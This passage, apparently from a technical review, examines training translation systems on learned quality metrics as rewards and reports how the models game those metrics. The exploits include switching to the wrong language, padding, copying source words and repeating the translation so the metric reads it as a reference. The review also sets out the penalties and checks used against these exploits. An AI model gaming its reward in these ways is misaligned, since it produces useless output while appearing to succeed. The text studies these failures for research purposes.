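| LLaMA | low-resource | COMET-QE-DA | 58.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| LLaMA | low-resource | COMET-QE-MQM | 58.6 | 61.5 | 64.8 |
| LLaMA | low-resource | UniTE | 58.6 | 68.6 | 69.0 |
| NLLB | low-resource | COMET-QE-DA | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |
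| NLLB | low-resource | COMET-QE-MQM | 59.4 | 51.9 | 65.6 |
| NLLB | low-resource | UniTE | 59.4 | 39.4 | 65.8 |

Plain RAFT raised BLEURT in eight of the twelve settings. With LLaMA on low-resource pairs and COMET-QE-DA as the reward, BLEURT rose 11 points, and the penalty made no real difference. These scores come from the round that did best on separate development data, so they don't show all of the over-optimisation. During training with COMET-QE-DA, BLEURT fell in three of the four settings while the reward rose. Where BLEURT had risen before falling, the team could use an earlier version of the system.

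For NLLB on the low-resource pairs, BLEURT fell from the start, and no early version was good enough. The results with COMET-QE-DA as the reward differ greatly by direction:

| Direction | COMET before | COMET, RAFT | BLEURT before | BLEURT, RAFT | BLEURT, RAFT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 83.1 | 85.2 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Ukrainian–English | 71.1 | 64.7 | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
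| Ukrainian–Czech | 73.2 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 57.3 | 73.8 | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| Average | 71.2 | 73.6 | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

COMET (here COMET-22, which compares each translation with a human reference) still rose on average. Most of the rise comes from Czech–Ukrainian, where COMET gained 16.5 points while BLEURT lost 13.3. In the two directions out of Ukrainian, COMET fell, but far less than BLEURT. The team read the outputs and found that a great many were in the wrong language. Scores on the character-overlap metric chrF support the BLEURT result, at only about 10 out of 100 in all three damaged directions.

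He et al. suspect that the COMET-QE models score text in the wrong language too highly, as Zouhar et al. found COMET-22 does. They also point out that open QE models and evaluation metrics are mostly trained on the same WMT ratings, so over-optimising for one can unintentionally over-optimise for the other.

It is unclear why NLLB collapsed and LLaMA did not. NLLB trained for twenty rounds and LLaMA for ten, and NLLB's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was ten times higher. NLLB may have moved further from its starting point as a result, so the comparison doesn't show that it is inherently more prone to collapse. The languages also matter, since the same training settings caused no such collapse on the high-resource pairs.

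With the penalty, BLEURT ended above its starting value in eleven of the twelve settings, and above plain RAFT in ten. In the worst case, COMET-QE-DA had preferred outputs in the wrong language. Once the rules excluded those outputs, training with the same QE model improved the system by 6.5 points.

The rules worked less well when He and colleagues applied them to minimum risk training, the method Yan and colleagues had used to expose BLEURT's faults. This method also over-optimised the reward, and it still did not train stably with a finite penalty of 1. RAFT discards a bad candidate altogether, whereas minimum risk training keeps it in the calculation with a lower reward.

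The gains also depended on what the system could already do. RAFT+ improved a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB, and larger versions gained more. But it did not help a network of the same design that had learned only from 80 million translation pairs, without NLLB's earlier multilingual training. When the system was already capable, RAFT+ needed little text. On low-resource pairs, LLaMA improved more from RAFT+ with about 10,000 source sentences than from further training on up to 3 million sentence pairs collected from the web.

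### Human preferences and remaining errors

Since automatic metrics could share the reward's faults, the team asked professional translators to compare LLaMA's output before and after RAFT+. The translators judged the later version better or equally good in 92.5% of English–Chinese cases and 87.3% of Chinese–English ones. This confirms that training on a QE reward can avoid doing harm, but it is weaker evidence of how much the training helps. BLEURT for English–Chinese had risen by at most 0.7 points, so many of the 92.5% may be ties. The translators did not see output from plain RAFT or from the low-resource systems, so no human evaluation measured the collapse or its repair.

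The two rules cannot detect a translation that has a normal length and is in the right language but has the wrong meaning. He and colleagues name hallucinations as the main example. The rules would also miss the wrong dates and names that COMET tolerates. One of the twelve settings probably shows the effect of such errors. With UniTE as the reward for NLLB on high-resource pairs, BLEURT fell slightly under plain RAFT and a little further under RAFT+, from 61.2 to 60.5. The team attribute the drop to errors unrelated to length or language. They also warn that language detectors are unreliable for languages with very little text, where a QE reward would be most useful.

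Later studies describe the same gap. *M²PO* (2025) reports that QE models often give too much weight to whether a text is well formed and too little to whether it is faithful. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), a system trained only on a COMET-type score learned to copy words from the source and to write vague paraphrases, which can easily satisfy both rules.

### What later projects kept and replaced

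The language rule also worked in a separate test. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) trained a small Llama model to translate from English into Chinese. It used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several translations of a source and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. The reward was the sum of BLEURT and a readability score. Training raised the share of outputs that were not in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%, and a large penalty for such outputs brought it down to 1.2%. The model exploited the readability score rather than a QE model, but the remedy is the same.

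Ichihara and colleagues also found that the way GRPO combines rewards is one cause of the problem. GRPO standardises only the sum of the rewards, so the reward that varies most has the most influence on training. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are 0.20 and 0.98. Standardising each reward before adding them kept non-Chinese output to 5.6% without a language rule and 0.6% with one. A developer who adds a mild length or language penalty to a widely varying QE score could face the same problem, because the penalty may be too small to affect training.

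For languages with little data, *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a language check but uses word alignment instead of a length range. Other projects add a word-overlap metric to the reward. *Translation with Thought* combines COMET with BLEU and subtracts a penalty for repeated phrases. *PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds chrF++ or BLEU to CometKiwi and gives repetitive or endless output a reward of −1.

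*CAT-Translate* (Jinnai, 2026) trains a Japanese–English system with the reference-free MetricX-24 as a reward, combined with BLEU and penalties for wrong length and changed formatting. MetricX-24 is not enough on its own because it gives its best score to an untranslated copy of the source and does not penalise stray formatting symbols or explanations added to the translation. BLEU scores an untranslated copy very low because the copy shares few words with a reference in another language.

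The drawback is that word overlap requires reference translations, and the main advantage of a QE reward was that it didn't need them. Word overlap also discourages good translations that use different words from the reference, such as those that MBR decoding with BLEURT chose in the 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues.

Tencent's Hunyuan team replaced the QE model with a language model in *Hy-MT2* (2026). This judge marks the errors in each translation and deducts points from 100, with 10 to 20 for a major error and 2 to 5 for a minor one. The rules remain, so severe repetition or a mixture of languages gives a reward of zero before the judge scores the text. For all other translations, the reward is the judge's score divided by 100, minus a length penalty. The penalty is half the difference in length between translation and reference, as a fraction of the reference's length, and is capped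 at 0.5. A translation 30% longer than the reference loses 0.15, as much as for a typical major error. The padded whisky heading is about four times as long as the correct one, so it would lose 0.5 even if the judge deducted nothing. The penalty is a sensible precaution with a language model as judge, given the preference for longer translations that Zhang and colleagues found in Gemini.

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, used no such rules. They trained NLLB with GRPO, using as the reward the average of the scores from CometKiwi and LaBSE, a model that measures how close sentences in different languages are in meaning. In the main experiment, chrF++ rose for all 13 target languages. Annotators compared 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages. For Traditional Chinese, where chrF++ had risen by 3.9 points,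 they preferred the trained system in 68% of cases and the original in 8%. For Turkish, Bengali and Polish, where it had risen by 2 points or less, they had no significant preference.

LaBSE is unlikely to have enforced the output language, since a copy of the source is by definition as similar to the source as possible. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and left the original network unchanged, which they credit with keeping the system close to its starting point. Varying the strength of a KL penalty, or removing it, made little difference.

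A longer run still ended in collapse for Tibetan, where chrF++ fell below 2, by a different route from the one He and colleagues had seen. GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into a training signal

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + 0.0001}.$$

Late in training, all the translations of a sentence had nearly the same reward, and the division magnified tiny differences. Two translations with rewards of 0.9 and 0.7 get signals of about +1 and −1. With rewards of 0.8001 and 0.7999, the signals are still +0.5 and −0.5, although the gap is a thousand times smaller and may well be noise. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues advise stopping early, at the version that does best on held-out text. They measured this with chrF++, which is independent of the reward. COMET would have been a poor choice in the low-resource experiment by He and colleagues, where the average COMET score was higher after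 the collapse than before.

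## xCOMET as a phrase-by-phrase training reward

The strongest evidence that training on a metric can work without ending in collapse comes from two studies by overlapping teams in Lisbon. One compared several ways of using a metric's sentence scores, and the other used xCOMET to score each part of a translation separately. Both report gains, but the strength of that evidence depends on who or what measured them. COMET, COMET-QE, CometKiwi and xCOMET are closely related, so a rise in one after training on another is weak evidence of better translation. BLEURT has a different design but was also trained on WMT ratings, while BLEU measures only word overlap and is unrelated to the reward.

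### Filtering, training and reranking compared

Ramos and colleagues used COMET and COMET-QE with T5, a general-purpose text model, at three stages: choosing the training data, reinforcement learning, and choosing among finished translations. The table gives their main results on two WMT test sets.

| Use of the metric | German: BLEU | BLEURT | COMET-QE | French: BLEU | BLEURT | COMET-QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
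| None | 35.0 | 74.7 | 39.5 | 31.5 | 66.2 | 5.3 |
| Filtering with COMET-QE | 35.5 | 75.9 | 42.0 | 35.6 | 68.1 | 13.5 |
| Filtering, then training on COMET-QE | 36.0 | 75.9 | 44.7 | 36.3 | 68.1 | 17.7 |
| Filtering, then reranking with COMET-QE | 31.5 | 75.9 | 53.8 | 30.0 | 66.2 | 39.1 |
| Filtering, then MBR with COMET | 33.6 | 76.5 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 69.8 | 27.0 |

Reranking raised COMET-QE far more than any other method, but it lowered BLEU by 4.0 points for German and 5.6 for French. The team suspect that it overfits to COMET-QE. Reinforcement learning raised COMET-QE much less but also raised BLEU by about half a point, so they consider it the better method.

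The BLEURT scores do not support that conclusion. Training on COMET-QE left BLEURT unchanged in both languages. On two test sets of transcribed talks, BLEURT fell slightly, by 0.1 and 0.4 points, while BLEU rose by 1.8 and 3.1. The evidence for filtering is stronger, because it raised both BLEU and BLEURT for both languages. A random subset of the same size did not improve the scores as much, so the benefit came from the choice of sentences.

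The choice of reward also made surprisingly little difference. Using BLEU as the reward raised COMET scores by 1.3 points for German and 1.6 for French, compared with 1.2 and 1.7 when COMET was the reward. Most of this gain may therefore come from changes that any reasonable reward would produce, rather than from COMET's ability to judge translations.

Using beam search to produce translations during training probably also made collapse less likely. It was chosen because random samples had scored lower. Beam search favours translations to which the system already assigns high probability, so training rarely encounters an unlikely translation that the metric overrates.

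Training does take less time overall than MBR decoding for anyone who translates more than about 4,200 sentences. Reinforcement learning for German took 288 minutes, once, while MBR decoding took 212 minutes to translate the 2,999 test sentences, against 5 minutes for ordinary decoding. But no human judged any of the output, so the study gives little basis for choosing between the two on quality.

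### From error spans to token rewards

A single score for a 40-word translation does not show which words were wrong, but xCOMET's error spans do. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, first posted in 2024 and published in a journal in 2026, turn those spans into a separate reward for every token:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if token } t \text{ is correct,} \\ 4 & \text{if it is in a minor error,} \\ 2 & \text{if it is in a major error,} \\ 1 & \text{if it is in a critical error.} \end{cases}$$

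xCOMET and the translation system may split words differently, so the program matches them by character position. A token that overlaps several error spans takes the worst severity among them.

The simplest training algorithm the team used, REINFORCE, shows how the two kinds of reward differ. With a sentence-level reward $R$, it maximises the expected value of

$$R(\hat{y}) \sum_t \log p_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, x),$$

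where $\hat{y}_{<t}$ is the part of the translation already written. With token-level rewards, it maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_t r_t \log p_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, x).$$

Suppose the source is *Die Apotheke schließt heute um sechs* ("The pharmacy closes at six today") and the system writes "The pharmacy close today at nine". If xCOMET marks the grammatical slip as minor and the wrong time as major, and each word is one token, the rewards are:

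| | The | pharmacy | close | today | at | nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level reward | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Sentence-level reward | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The sentence-level figure follows from the MQM rule, with a penalty of 1 + 5 = 6 out of 25. When REINFORCE uses that figure as the reward, it strengthens "nine" as much as "pharmacy". With token-level rewards, it strengthens "nine" only a quarter as much as "pharmacy", and "six" in the same place would have received the full reward of 8.

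For their main results, the team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also trains a second network to predict the reward still to come. Call its prediction before token $t$ $V_t$. The training signal for a token, known as its advantage, is

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much credit or blame a token receives for what follows it. If the system writes "six" half the time and "nine" the other half, an accurate prediction before the last word is 5. The advantage is then +3 for "six" and −3 for "nine", so training raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other.

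If the second network's predictions were perfect, sentence scores would identify the same error. The translation with "six" scores 0.96 and the one with "nine" scores 0.76, so the advantages would be +0.10 and −0.10. But the network has to learn those predictions from one score per translation, which is much harder than learning from one per token.

Token rewards also have drawbacks. xCOMET locates errors poorly, as its low agreement with annotators' spans showed, so many tokens receive the wrong reward. Omissions are hard to penalise because the missing words have no tokens. Because all the rewards are positive, extra words always raise the total. The translation above earns 38. If the system added ten words of invented text, all marked critical, it would earn 48, as much as a perfect six-word translation. The team say that PPO's limit on the size of each update helps to control this bias.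 The reward has no separate length rule like the one He and colleagues needed.

### Gains with three translation systems

Ramos and colleagues tested three systems: the 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB; Tower, a 7-billion-parameter language model specialised in translation; and Gemma 2, a general language model with 9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each on ordinary translation pairs, then trained it further with xCOMET's smaller version as the reward. These are the results for English–German on WMT's 2024 test set:

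| System | Training | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET-22 | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | translation pairs only | 37.9 | 61.4 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| NLLB | then sentence-level reward | 37.9 | 60.4 | 65.5 | 82.8 |
| NLLB | then token-level reward | 39.4 | 62.3 | 66.4 | 83.6 |
| Tower | translation pairs only | 45.1 | 69.2 | 72.2 | 88.9 |
| Tower | then sentence-level reward | 45.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 | 90.5 |
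| Tower | then token-level reward | 46.9 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 91.9 |
| Gemma | translation pairs only | 35.2 | 66.1 | 69.9 | 86.1 |
| Gemma | then sentence-level reward | 36.2 | 66.9 | 70.8 | 87.2 |
| Gemma | then token-level reward | 36.9 | 68.0 | 71.1 | 88.1 |

The last two columns are weak evidence, since xCOMET was the reward and COMET-22 is closely related to it. BLEU and BLEURT are stronger evidence, and both rose for all three systems. The team also trained NLLB on four other test directions, between English and German and between English and French. Across all seven comparisons, token-level training raised BLEURT by 0.4 to 2.6 points, and it raised BLEU in six. This is much better support than the earlier study had for its sentence-level rewards. The BLEU gains are also evidence against heavy padding, because BLEU falls when a translation contains many words that are not in the reference.

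After token-level training, chrF fell by about 7 points on both English–French test sets, even though BLEU rose slightly. The team attributes this to the system now choosing good translations with different wording, but that should lower BLEU as well. The chrF score also fell in a run with different token rewards, which left BLEU and the neural metrics almost unchanged, so better wording can hardly be the whole explanation.

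To check this, the team looked at English–German translations where chrF had fallen most relative to xCOMET, and found that human raters preferred the token-trained output. One source sentence begins "I'm splurging on a new set of frames". The system trained on sentence scores wrote, in German, that the speaker had bought new glasses. The token-trained one wrote "Ich gönne mir ein neues Brillengestell" ("I'm treating myself to a new frame"), which keeps both the indulgence and the frame. chrF dropped from 37.8 to 33.8, xCOMET rose from 95.2 to 95.5, and the human rating rose from 76 to 92. Such examples show that chrF can fall even when a translation improves. But they come from German, where chrF rose on average, so they don't explain the French results.

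The team also claim that token-level training is more stable. In two runs with NLLB, the average reward rose steadily with token-level rewards and more erratically with sentence-level ones, although the two scales are not directly comparable. A steady rise is convenient for a developer but does not show that translation quality is improving. In experiments by He and colleagues, the reward kept rising while the system switched to the wrong language.

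Measured by COMET-22, the lead of token-level training grew with the length of the source. The training data consisted mainly of short sentences, whereas the 2024 test set has many short paragraphs. Short inputs seem to benefit too, since Tower scored 74.7 on COMET-22 with token-level rewards throughout, but 73.2 when the team used sentence-level rewards on short inputs and token-level rewards only on long ones. xCOMET is much slower than BLEU, however, taking about 0.08 seconds per token, nearly 400 times as long.

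### Only one severity map helped

The choice of 8, 4, 2 and 1 turned out to be critical. Ramos and colleagues tried four other maps on English–French with NLLB:

| Severity map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | BLEURT | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | – | – | – | – | 74.4 | 86.0 |
| Chosen map | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 75.6 | 87.2 |
| Negative version | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 74.4 | 85.9 |
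| MQM-style penalties | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 74.3 | 86.0 |
| Reversed MQM | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 70.5 | 82.2 |
| Right or wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 74.2 | 85.9 |

Three of the five maps made almost no difference, and one made the system much worse. The team conclude that gradual steps between severities work best and that abrupt ones destabilise training. Step size may partly explain the results, but the negative version has equally gradual steps and brought no improvement.

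The sign of the rewards may also matter. If correct words receive zero or negative rewards, a shorter translation loses fewer points, and the system isn't penalised for leaving out a difficult phrase. With the chosen map, the system misses out on up to 8 points for each word it omits. But reversed MQM also has no negative rewards, and it did worst, so a good map may need both gradual steps and positive values. This comparison used the same test set as the main English–French results, which could slightly inflate the gain there. The German gains avoid this problem because they were measured on other test sets.

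The gain from marking errors phrase by phrase also depended on the training algorithm. Token-level rewards raised COMET-22 by 1.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning when the model was trained with PPO, but by only 0.2 when it was trained with REINFORCE.

### Training on pairs ranked by a metric

A developer can avoid both severity maps and step-by-step rewards by training on pairs, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a variant designed for translation, drops DPO's comparison with the starting system, so the developer doesn't need to run a second network. Its loss for a source $x$, a better translation $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$ is

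$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right) - \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the ratio counts. The second term keeps the better translation probable in itself. Without it, the system could reduce the loss by making both translations improbable, as long as the worse one fell faster.

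The pairs record only which translation scored higher. Unless the developer requires a minimum gap, a difference of 0.003 produces the same kind of label as a difference of 0.5. In the customer review about the seller's stock, xCOMET scored the wrong translation higher by no more than 0.003.

Ramos and colleagues used CPO as a rival to their own method. They sampled 16 translations of each source, scored them and the human reference with xCOMET, and built the pairs from those scores. Two professional translators then rated 200 English–German translations from each NLLB system on the DA scale from 0 to 100:

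| Output | Translator 1 | Translator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation pairs only | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| CPO with xCOMET | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| Sentence-level reward | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Token-level reward | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human reference | 76.0 | 60.0 |

Both translators rated the CPO output below that of the system with no metric training. Yet on the full test set, using CPO to train on xCOMET's preferences had raised xCOMET from 95.0 to 95.3, as well as two other learned metrics, BLEURT from 76.4 to 76.7 and CometKiwi from 72.6 to 73.1. BLEU and COMET-22 fell. The differences are small.

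The result is weaker evidence against CPO as a method. The team that ran CPO had a competing method, used the same general settings for every system, and built the preference pairs before training began. As the system changed, the pairs no longer represented its current mistakes. PPO scores new translations throughout training, which the team consider a main reason for its better results.

Preference training can also use translations generated during training. Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, developed a batched version of DPO. The system translates a batch of sentences, a QE model ranks the translations, and the system trains on the resulting pairs before translating the next batch. Uhlig and colleagues argue that ordinary training data do not match what users want from a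 translation, and that human preferences, as captured by the QE model, can correct the mismatch.

Uhlig and colleagues trained a multilingual system on only some of its languages and report improvements in all of them. A fault specific to one language would be unlikely to spread to the others, so the result suggests that the system learned something general, perhaps a better idea of what a translation should be, or perhaps a style that the QE model overrates. Automatic metrics might not distinguish the two, but the team also confirmed the improvement by human evaluation, which supports QE-based training more strongly than metric scores alone would. The abstract does not give the size of the gain.

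### Did the translators prefer token-level rewards?

The human ratings of NLLB's output support reward training in general. Both translators rated the sentence-level and token-level versions above ordinary fine-tuning, by 1.9 to 3.4 points. Because people gave these scores, a fault shared by xCOMET and the other metrics cannot explain the improvement. The gain is modest and was measured on 200 sentences in one language pair.

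The translators' ratings do not support the claim that token-level rewards are better. One translator rated the two versions almost equal, and the other preferred the sentence-level one by 1.5 points. Yet token-level training had scored clearly higher than sentence-level training on the same test set, with 88.3 against 87.2 on COMET-22 and 77.6 against 76.7 on BLEURT. At least for NLLB on these short sentences, the metrics overstated the benefit of the finer rewards.

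Ramos and colleagues therefore ran another human evaluation, with Tower as the system and longer texts from the 2024 test set. They took 50 sources from each of four length ranges, up to 1,000 characters. This time, token-level training scored higher on average, at 82.6 against 80.3, and the difference was larger for longer texts. The two annotators' scores correlated at 0.59, which is reasonable for this kind of task.

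This is the best evidence that phrase-by-phrase rewards add something, and it fits the reasoning behind them, since a single score is least informative for a long text. But the raters did not see Tower's output from before reward training, so the 2.3 points measure only the advantage of one kind of reward over the other, not the total benefit of training on xCOMET. Nobody rated the French or the Gemma output.

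### Rewards for translating idioms

Idioms are a harder test of a metric, because a word-for-word translation can look faithful and still be wrong. For example, the Chinese idiom that literally means "draw a snake and add feet" refers to spoiling something by overdoing it. In *A Rising Tide Lifts All Boats*, Agarwal, He and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), to translate Chinese and Hindi idioms into English. They used GRPO with four translations per idiom. The training set had 1,000 Chinese and 800 Hindi idioms, and GPT-5 generated some of the Hindi ones.

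They tried four rewards, all based on COMET models, and report the average gain over the untrained models for each:

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| CometKiwi score of the translation, given the idiom | 13.2 |
| Minus the CometKiwi score of the translation, given a literal English version | 13.2 |
| The two combined | 13.6 |
| COMET-22 score, given the idiom and a reference | 14.6 |

The average of the four is 13.67, the source of the claim that idiom translation improved by about 14 points. A "point" here is one unit of a composite:

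$$p = \frac{\text{COMET-22} + \text{CometKiwi} + \text{ROUGE} + \text{embedding similarity} + 20 \times \text{judge}}{5}.$$

ROUGE counts the words a translation shares with the reference, embedding similarity compares vectors that represent the meanings of the two texts, and the judge is a language model that gives a mark from 1 to 5. The other two of the five parts are the reward models themselves. If each of those two rose by 34 points and the other three did not change, the composite would still show the whole gain. The three parts that do not depend on the reward could show a real improvement, but the composite mixes them with scores that the training was designed to raise, and no human judged the translations.

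The result for the second reward in the table is also a reason for caution. That reward depends only on how much the output differs from the literal version, not on the idiom itself. "The weather is nice today" would probably earn a high reward as a translation of the snake idiom. Yet this reward produced almost exactly the same gain as the one that compares the translation with the idiom. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the similar results as a sign that QE rewards are robust.

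Another explanation is that all four rewards taught the models something simpler, such as answering with only a short English phrase. The untrained models scored very low. On Chinese idioms, for example, Qwen scored 8 out of 100 on ROUGE and 1.8 out of 5 from the judge. Training also raised the composite by 8.4 points on ordinary sentences, and models trained on Chinese idioms did slightly better on Hindi idioms than models trained on Hindi ones. A general improvement in how the models answer would explain this pattern more easily than better knowledge of particular idioms.

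The method also depends on a reward that scores idiomatic translations above literal ones. Agarwal and colleagues expect COMET models to have learned this from human-rated translations, but they report no direct test. They acknowledge that a system trained this way can only be as good as the metric. After training, the best dedicated translation model still scored 7.9 points higher than their system on ordinary sentences.

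## Repairing the reward during training: WALAR and RIVAL

He and colleagues prevented collapse with two hard rules, one for length and one for language. Two later projects changed more of the reward. WALAR, by Liu and colleagues, trains a translation system on source text alone. It keeps a QE model fixed and adds scores for errors that the model fails to penalise. *RIVAL*, by Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), instead repeatedly retrains the reward model on recent translations from the system being trained.

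### High scores for text that is not a translation

Systems that Liu and colleagues trained on a QE score alone learned to produce several kinds of useless text. One of their examples is an English sentence about the shared aim of USA Gymnastics and the US Olympic Committee to make sport safe, where the requested language was Chinese. MetricX scores are shown here with the sign reversed, so 0 is the best score and −25 the worst.

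| Output | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| Korean translation | 97.9 | −2.36 |
| English paraphrase of the source | 99.2 | −3.08 |
| Chinese translation with an invented clause | 81.1 | −2.05 |
| Chinese translation, written twice | 90.0 | −2.91 |

(The paper prints the paraphrase's xCOMET score as −99.19, presumably a misprint, since the scale has no negative values.) A minor error counts for 1 point on the MQM scale, so the MetricX scores for all four outputs are typical of translations with two or three minor errors. In the invented clause, athletes can concentrate on training without worrying about safety. The output containing it has the highest MetricX score of the four and the lowest xCOMET score.

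In more extreme examples, a French sentence should have been translated into German, but MetricX gave −0.35 to an Italian translation and −0.37 to a French paraphrase. Liu and colleagues don't report scores for correct translations of the same sentences. The examples therefore show that bad output can score well, but not that it scores higher than good output. The evidence for the stronger claim comes from the training runs.

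The repeated translation exploits the way these metrics take their input. MetricX and xCOMET can both score a translation with or without a reference, and they receive all the texts joined together. If a system writes its translation, then a heading, then the same translation again, the metric can treat the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. After training on the QE score alone, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters did this in every output, but the larger models did not.

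### How GRPO works

WALAR trains the system with GRPO, which uses the average reward of a group of translations instead of the second network that PPO needs. The system samples $G$ translations of each source sentence (eight in WALAR). The advantage $A_k$ of each translation $y_k$ is its reward standardised within the group.

Let $\rho_k$ be the probability of $y_k$ under the updated system divided by its probability when it was sampled. For each source sentence, the update increases

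$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\min\left(\rho_k A_k,\ \text{clip}(\rho_k,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_k\right) - \beta\,\text{KL}.$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With WALAR's value of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a good translation's probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit, so a single update can't change the system much. The KL penalty is the usual one, with weight $\beta = 0.01$.

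GRPO calculates each translation's advantage relative to the others in its group, so it reinforces the best of eight translations even when all eight are bad. *GRRM* (2026) acknowledges this problem for a reward model that ranks a group's translations together, and suggests adding a requirement for absolute quality. Sampling more translations doesn't necessarily help. When Ichihara and colleagues trained an English–Japanese system on BLEURT plus a readability score, increasing the samples per source from two to six raised readability from 0.77 to 0.87 but lowered BLEURT from 0.67 to 0.64. A larger group probably gives the system more chances to produce text that one of the rewards overrates.

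### The WALAR reward

For a source $x$ and a translation $y$, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language,} \\ \text{MetricX}(x,y) + 20\,F_1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$F_1$ measures how well the words of the translation match those of the source. To compute it, an embedding model called BGE-M3 turns every token into a vector, and a program links a source token to a translation token if their vectors are similar enough in both directions. Precision is the number of links divided by the length of the translation, and recall is the number of links divided by the length of the source. Invented text lowers precision and omissions lower recall. With $L$ links, $m$ source tokens and $n$ translation tokens, the combined score simplifies to

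$$F_1 = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

Here is an example with invented counts and MetricX scores, for a source of 20 tokens:

| Translation | Tokens | Links | $F_1$ | MetricX | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | −2.9 | 15.1 |
| Padded | 30 | 18 | 0.72 | −2.1 | 12.3 |
| Faithful, wrong language | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | −2.4 | −25 |

MetricX alone would rank the padded translation above the faithful one. Word alignment reverses that order, but it can't detect the wrong language, because BGE-M3 gives similar vectors to words with the same meaning in any language. Without the language check, the last translation would get the highest reward, 15.6.

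The alignment score has its own flaw. A word copied from the source matches itself very well, so the system can raise $F_1$ by leaving source words untranslated. GlotLID, the language detector that Liu and colleagues used, often missed this mixed-language output, so they added a second program, MaskLID, which removes stretches of text in another language before the alignment. The copied words then produce no links, but their source words still count towards $m$, so $F_1$ falls.

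GRPO's relative scoring also affects how the checks work. In a group of four faithful and four padded translations from the table, the advantages are +1 for the faithful translations and −1 for the padded ones. Replacing one padded translation with one in the wrong language changes the advantages to +0.47 for the faithful translations, +0.25 for the remaining padded ones and −2.63 for the one in the wrong language. Training on that group makes padding slightly more probable, because the wrong-language translation pulls the average reward below that of the padded ones. This should matter less as wrong-language output becomes rare. If all eight translations are in the wrong language, they all get the same reward of −25, so the system learns nothing from them.

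WALAR needs a system that can already translate a little. Liu and colleagues trained only on language directions where the starting system scored between 1 and 20 on spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits text into word pieces the same way for every language. This left 1,016 directions for the full training set, with 250 news sentences each. Training needs no human translations, but choosing the directions does, because spBLEU compares the system's output with a reference translation.

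### Results over 1,414 language directions

Liu and colleagues trained three language models and tested them on FLORES-101, a collection of the same sentences in about a hundred languages. The 1,414 test directions all have English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese or Swahili as the source or target. Each cell below gives the average before and after training:

| System | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX |
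|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.75 → 14.25 | 54.06 → 57.90 | −11.79 → −10.42 |
| TranslateGemma-4B | 16.01 → 16.97 | 63.16 → 66.14 | −8.32 → −6.75 |
| LLaMAX3-8B | 17.27 → 19.49 | 64.97 → 71.34 | −7.42 → −5.40 |

The MetricX column is the weakest evidence, because MetricX was also the reward. In the test it used a human reference as well as the source, but it is the same network and probably has many of the same faults. xCOMET has different developers but was also trained on WMT ratings, and the gymnastics example shows that it overrates similar errors.

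Liu and colleagues gave any translation in the wrong language the worst possible score on both metrics. This prevents the most obvious way of gaming the metrics, but it also means part of the gain comes from using the right language. In a separate count, the share of LLaMAX3's output in the wrong language fell from 7.7% to 4.4%. If each corrected translation went from 0 to about 70 on xCOMET, this would account for roughly 2 of the 6.4 points gained.

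The team also had Gemini 3 Flash score LLaMAX3's translations from 0 to 100, given the source and a human reference. The average rose from 57.25 to 67.03, just above the 66 that the prompt defines as a good translation with only minor issues. The training didn't use Gemini, so this is better evidence than the MetricX score. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier Gemini model preferred long translations, but such a preference is unlikely to explain the rise, because training made LLaMAX3's output shorter.

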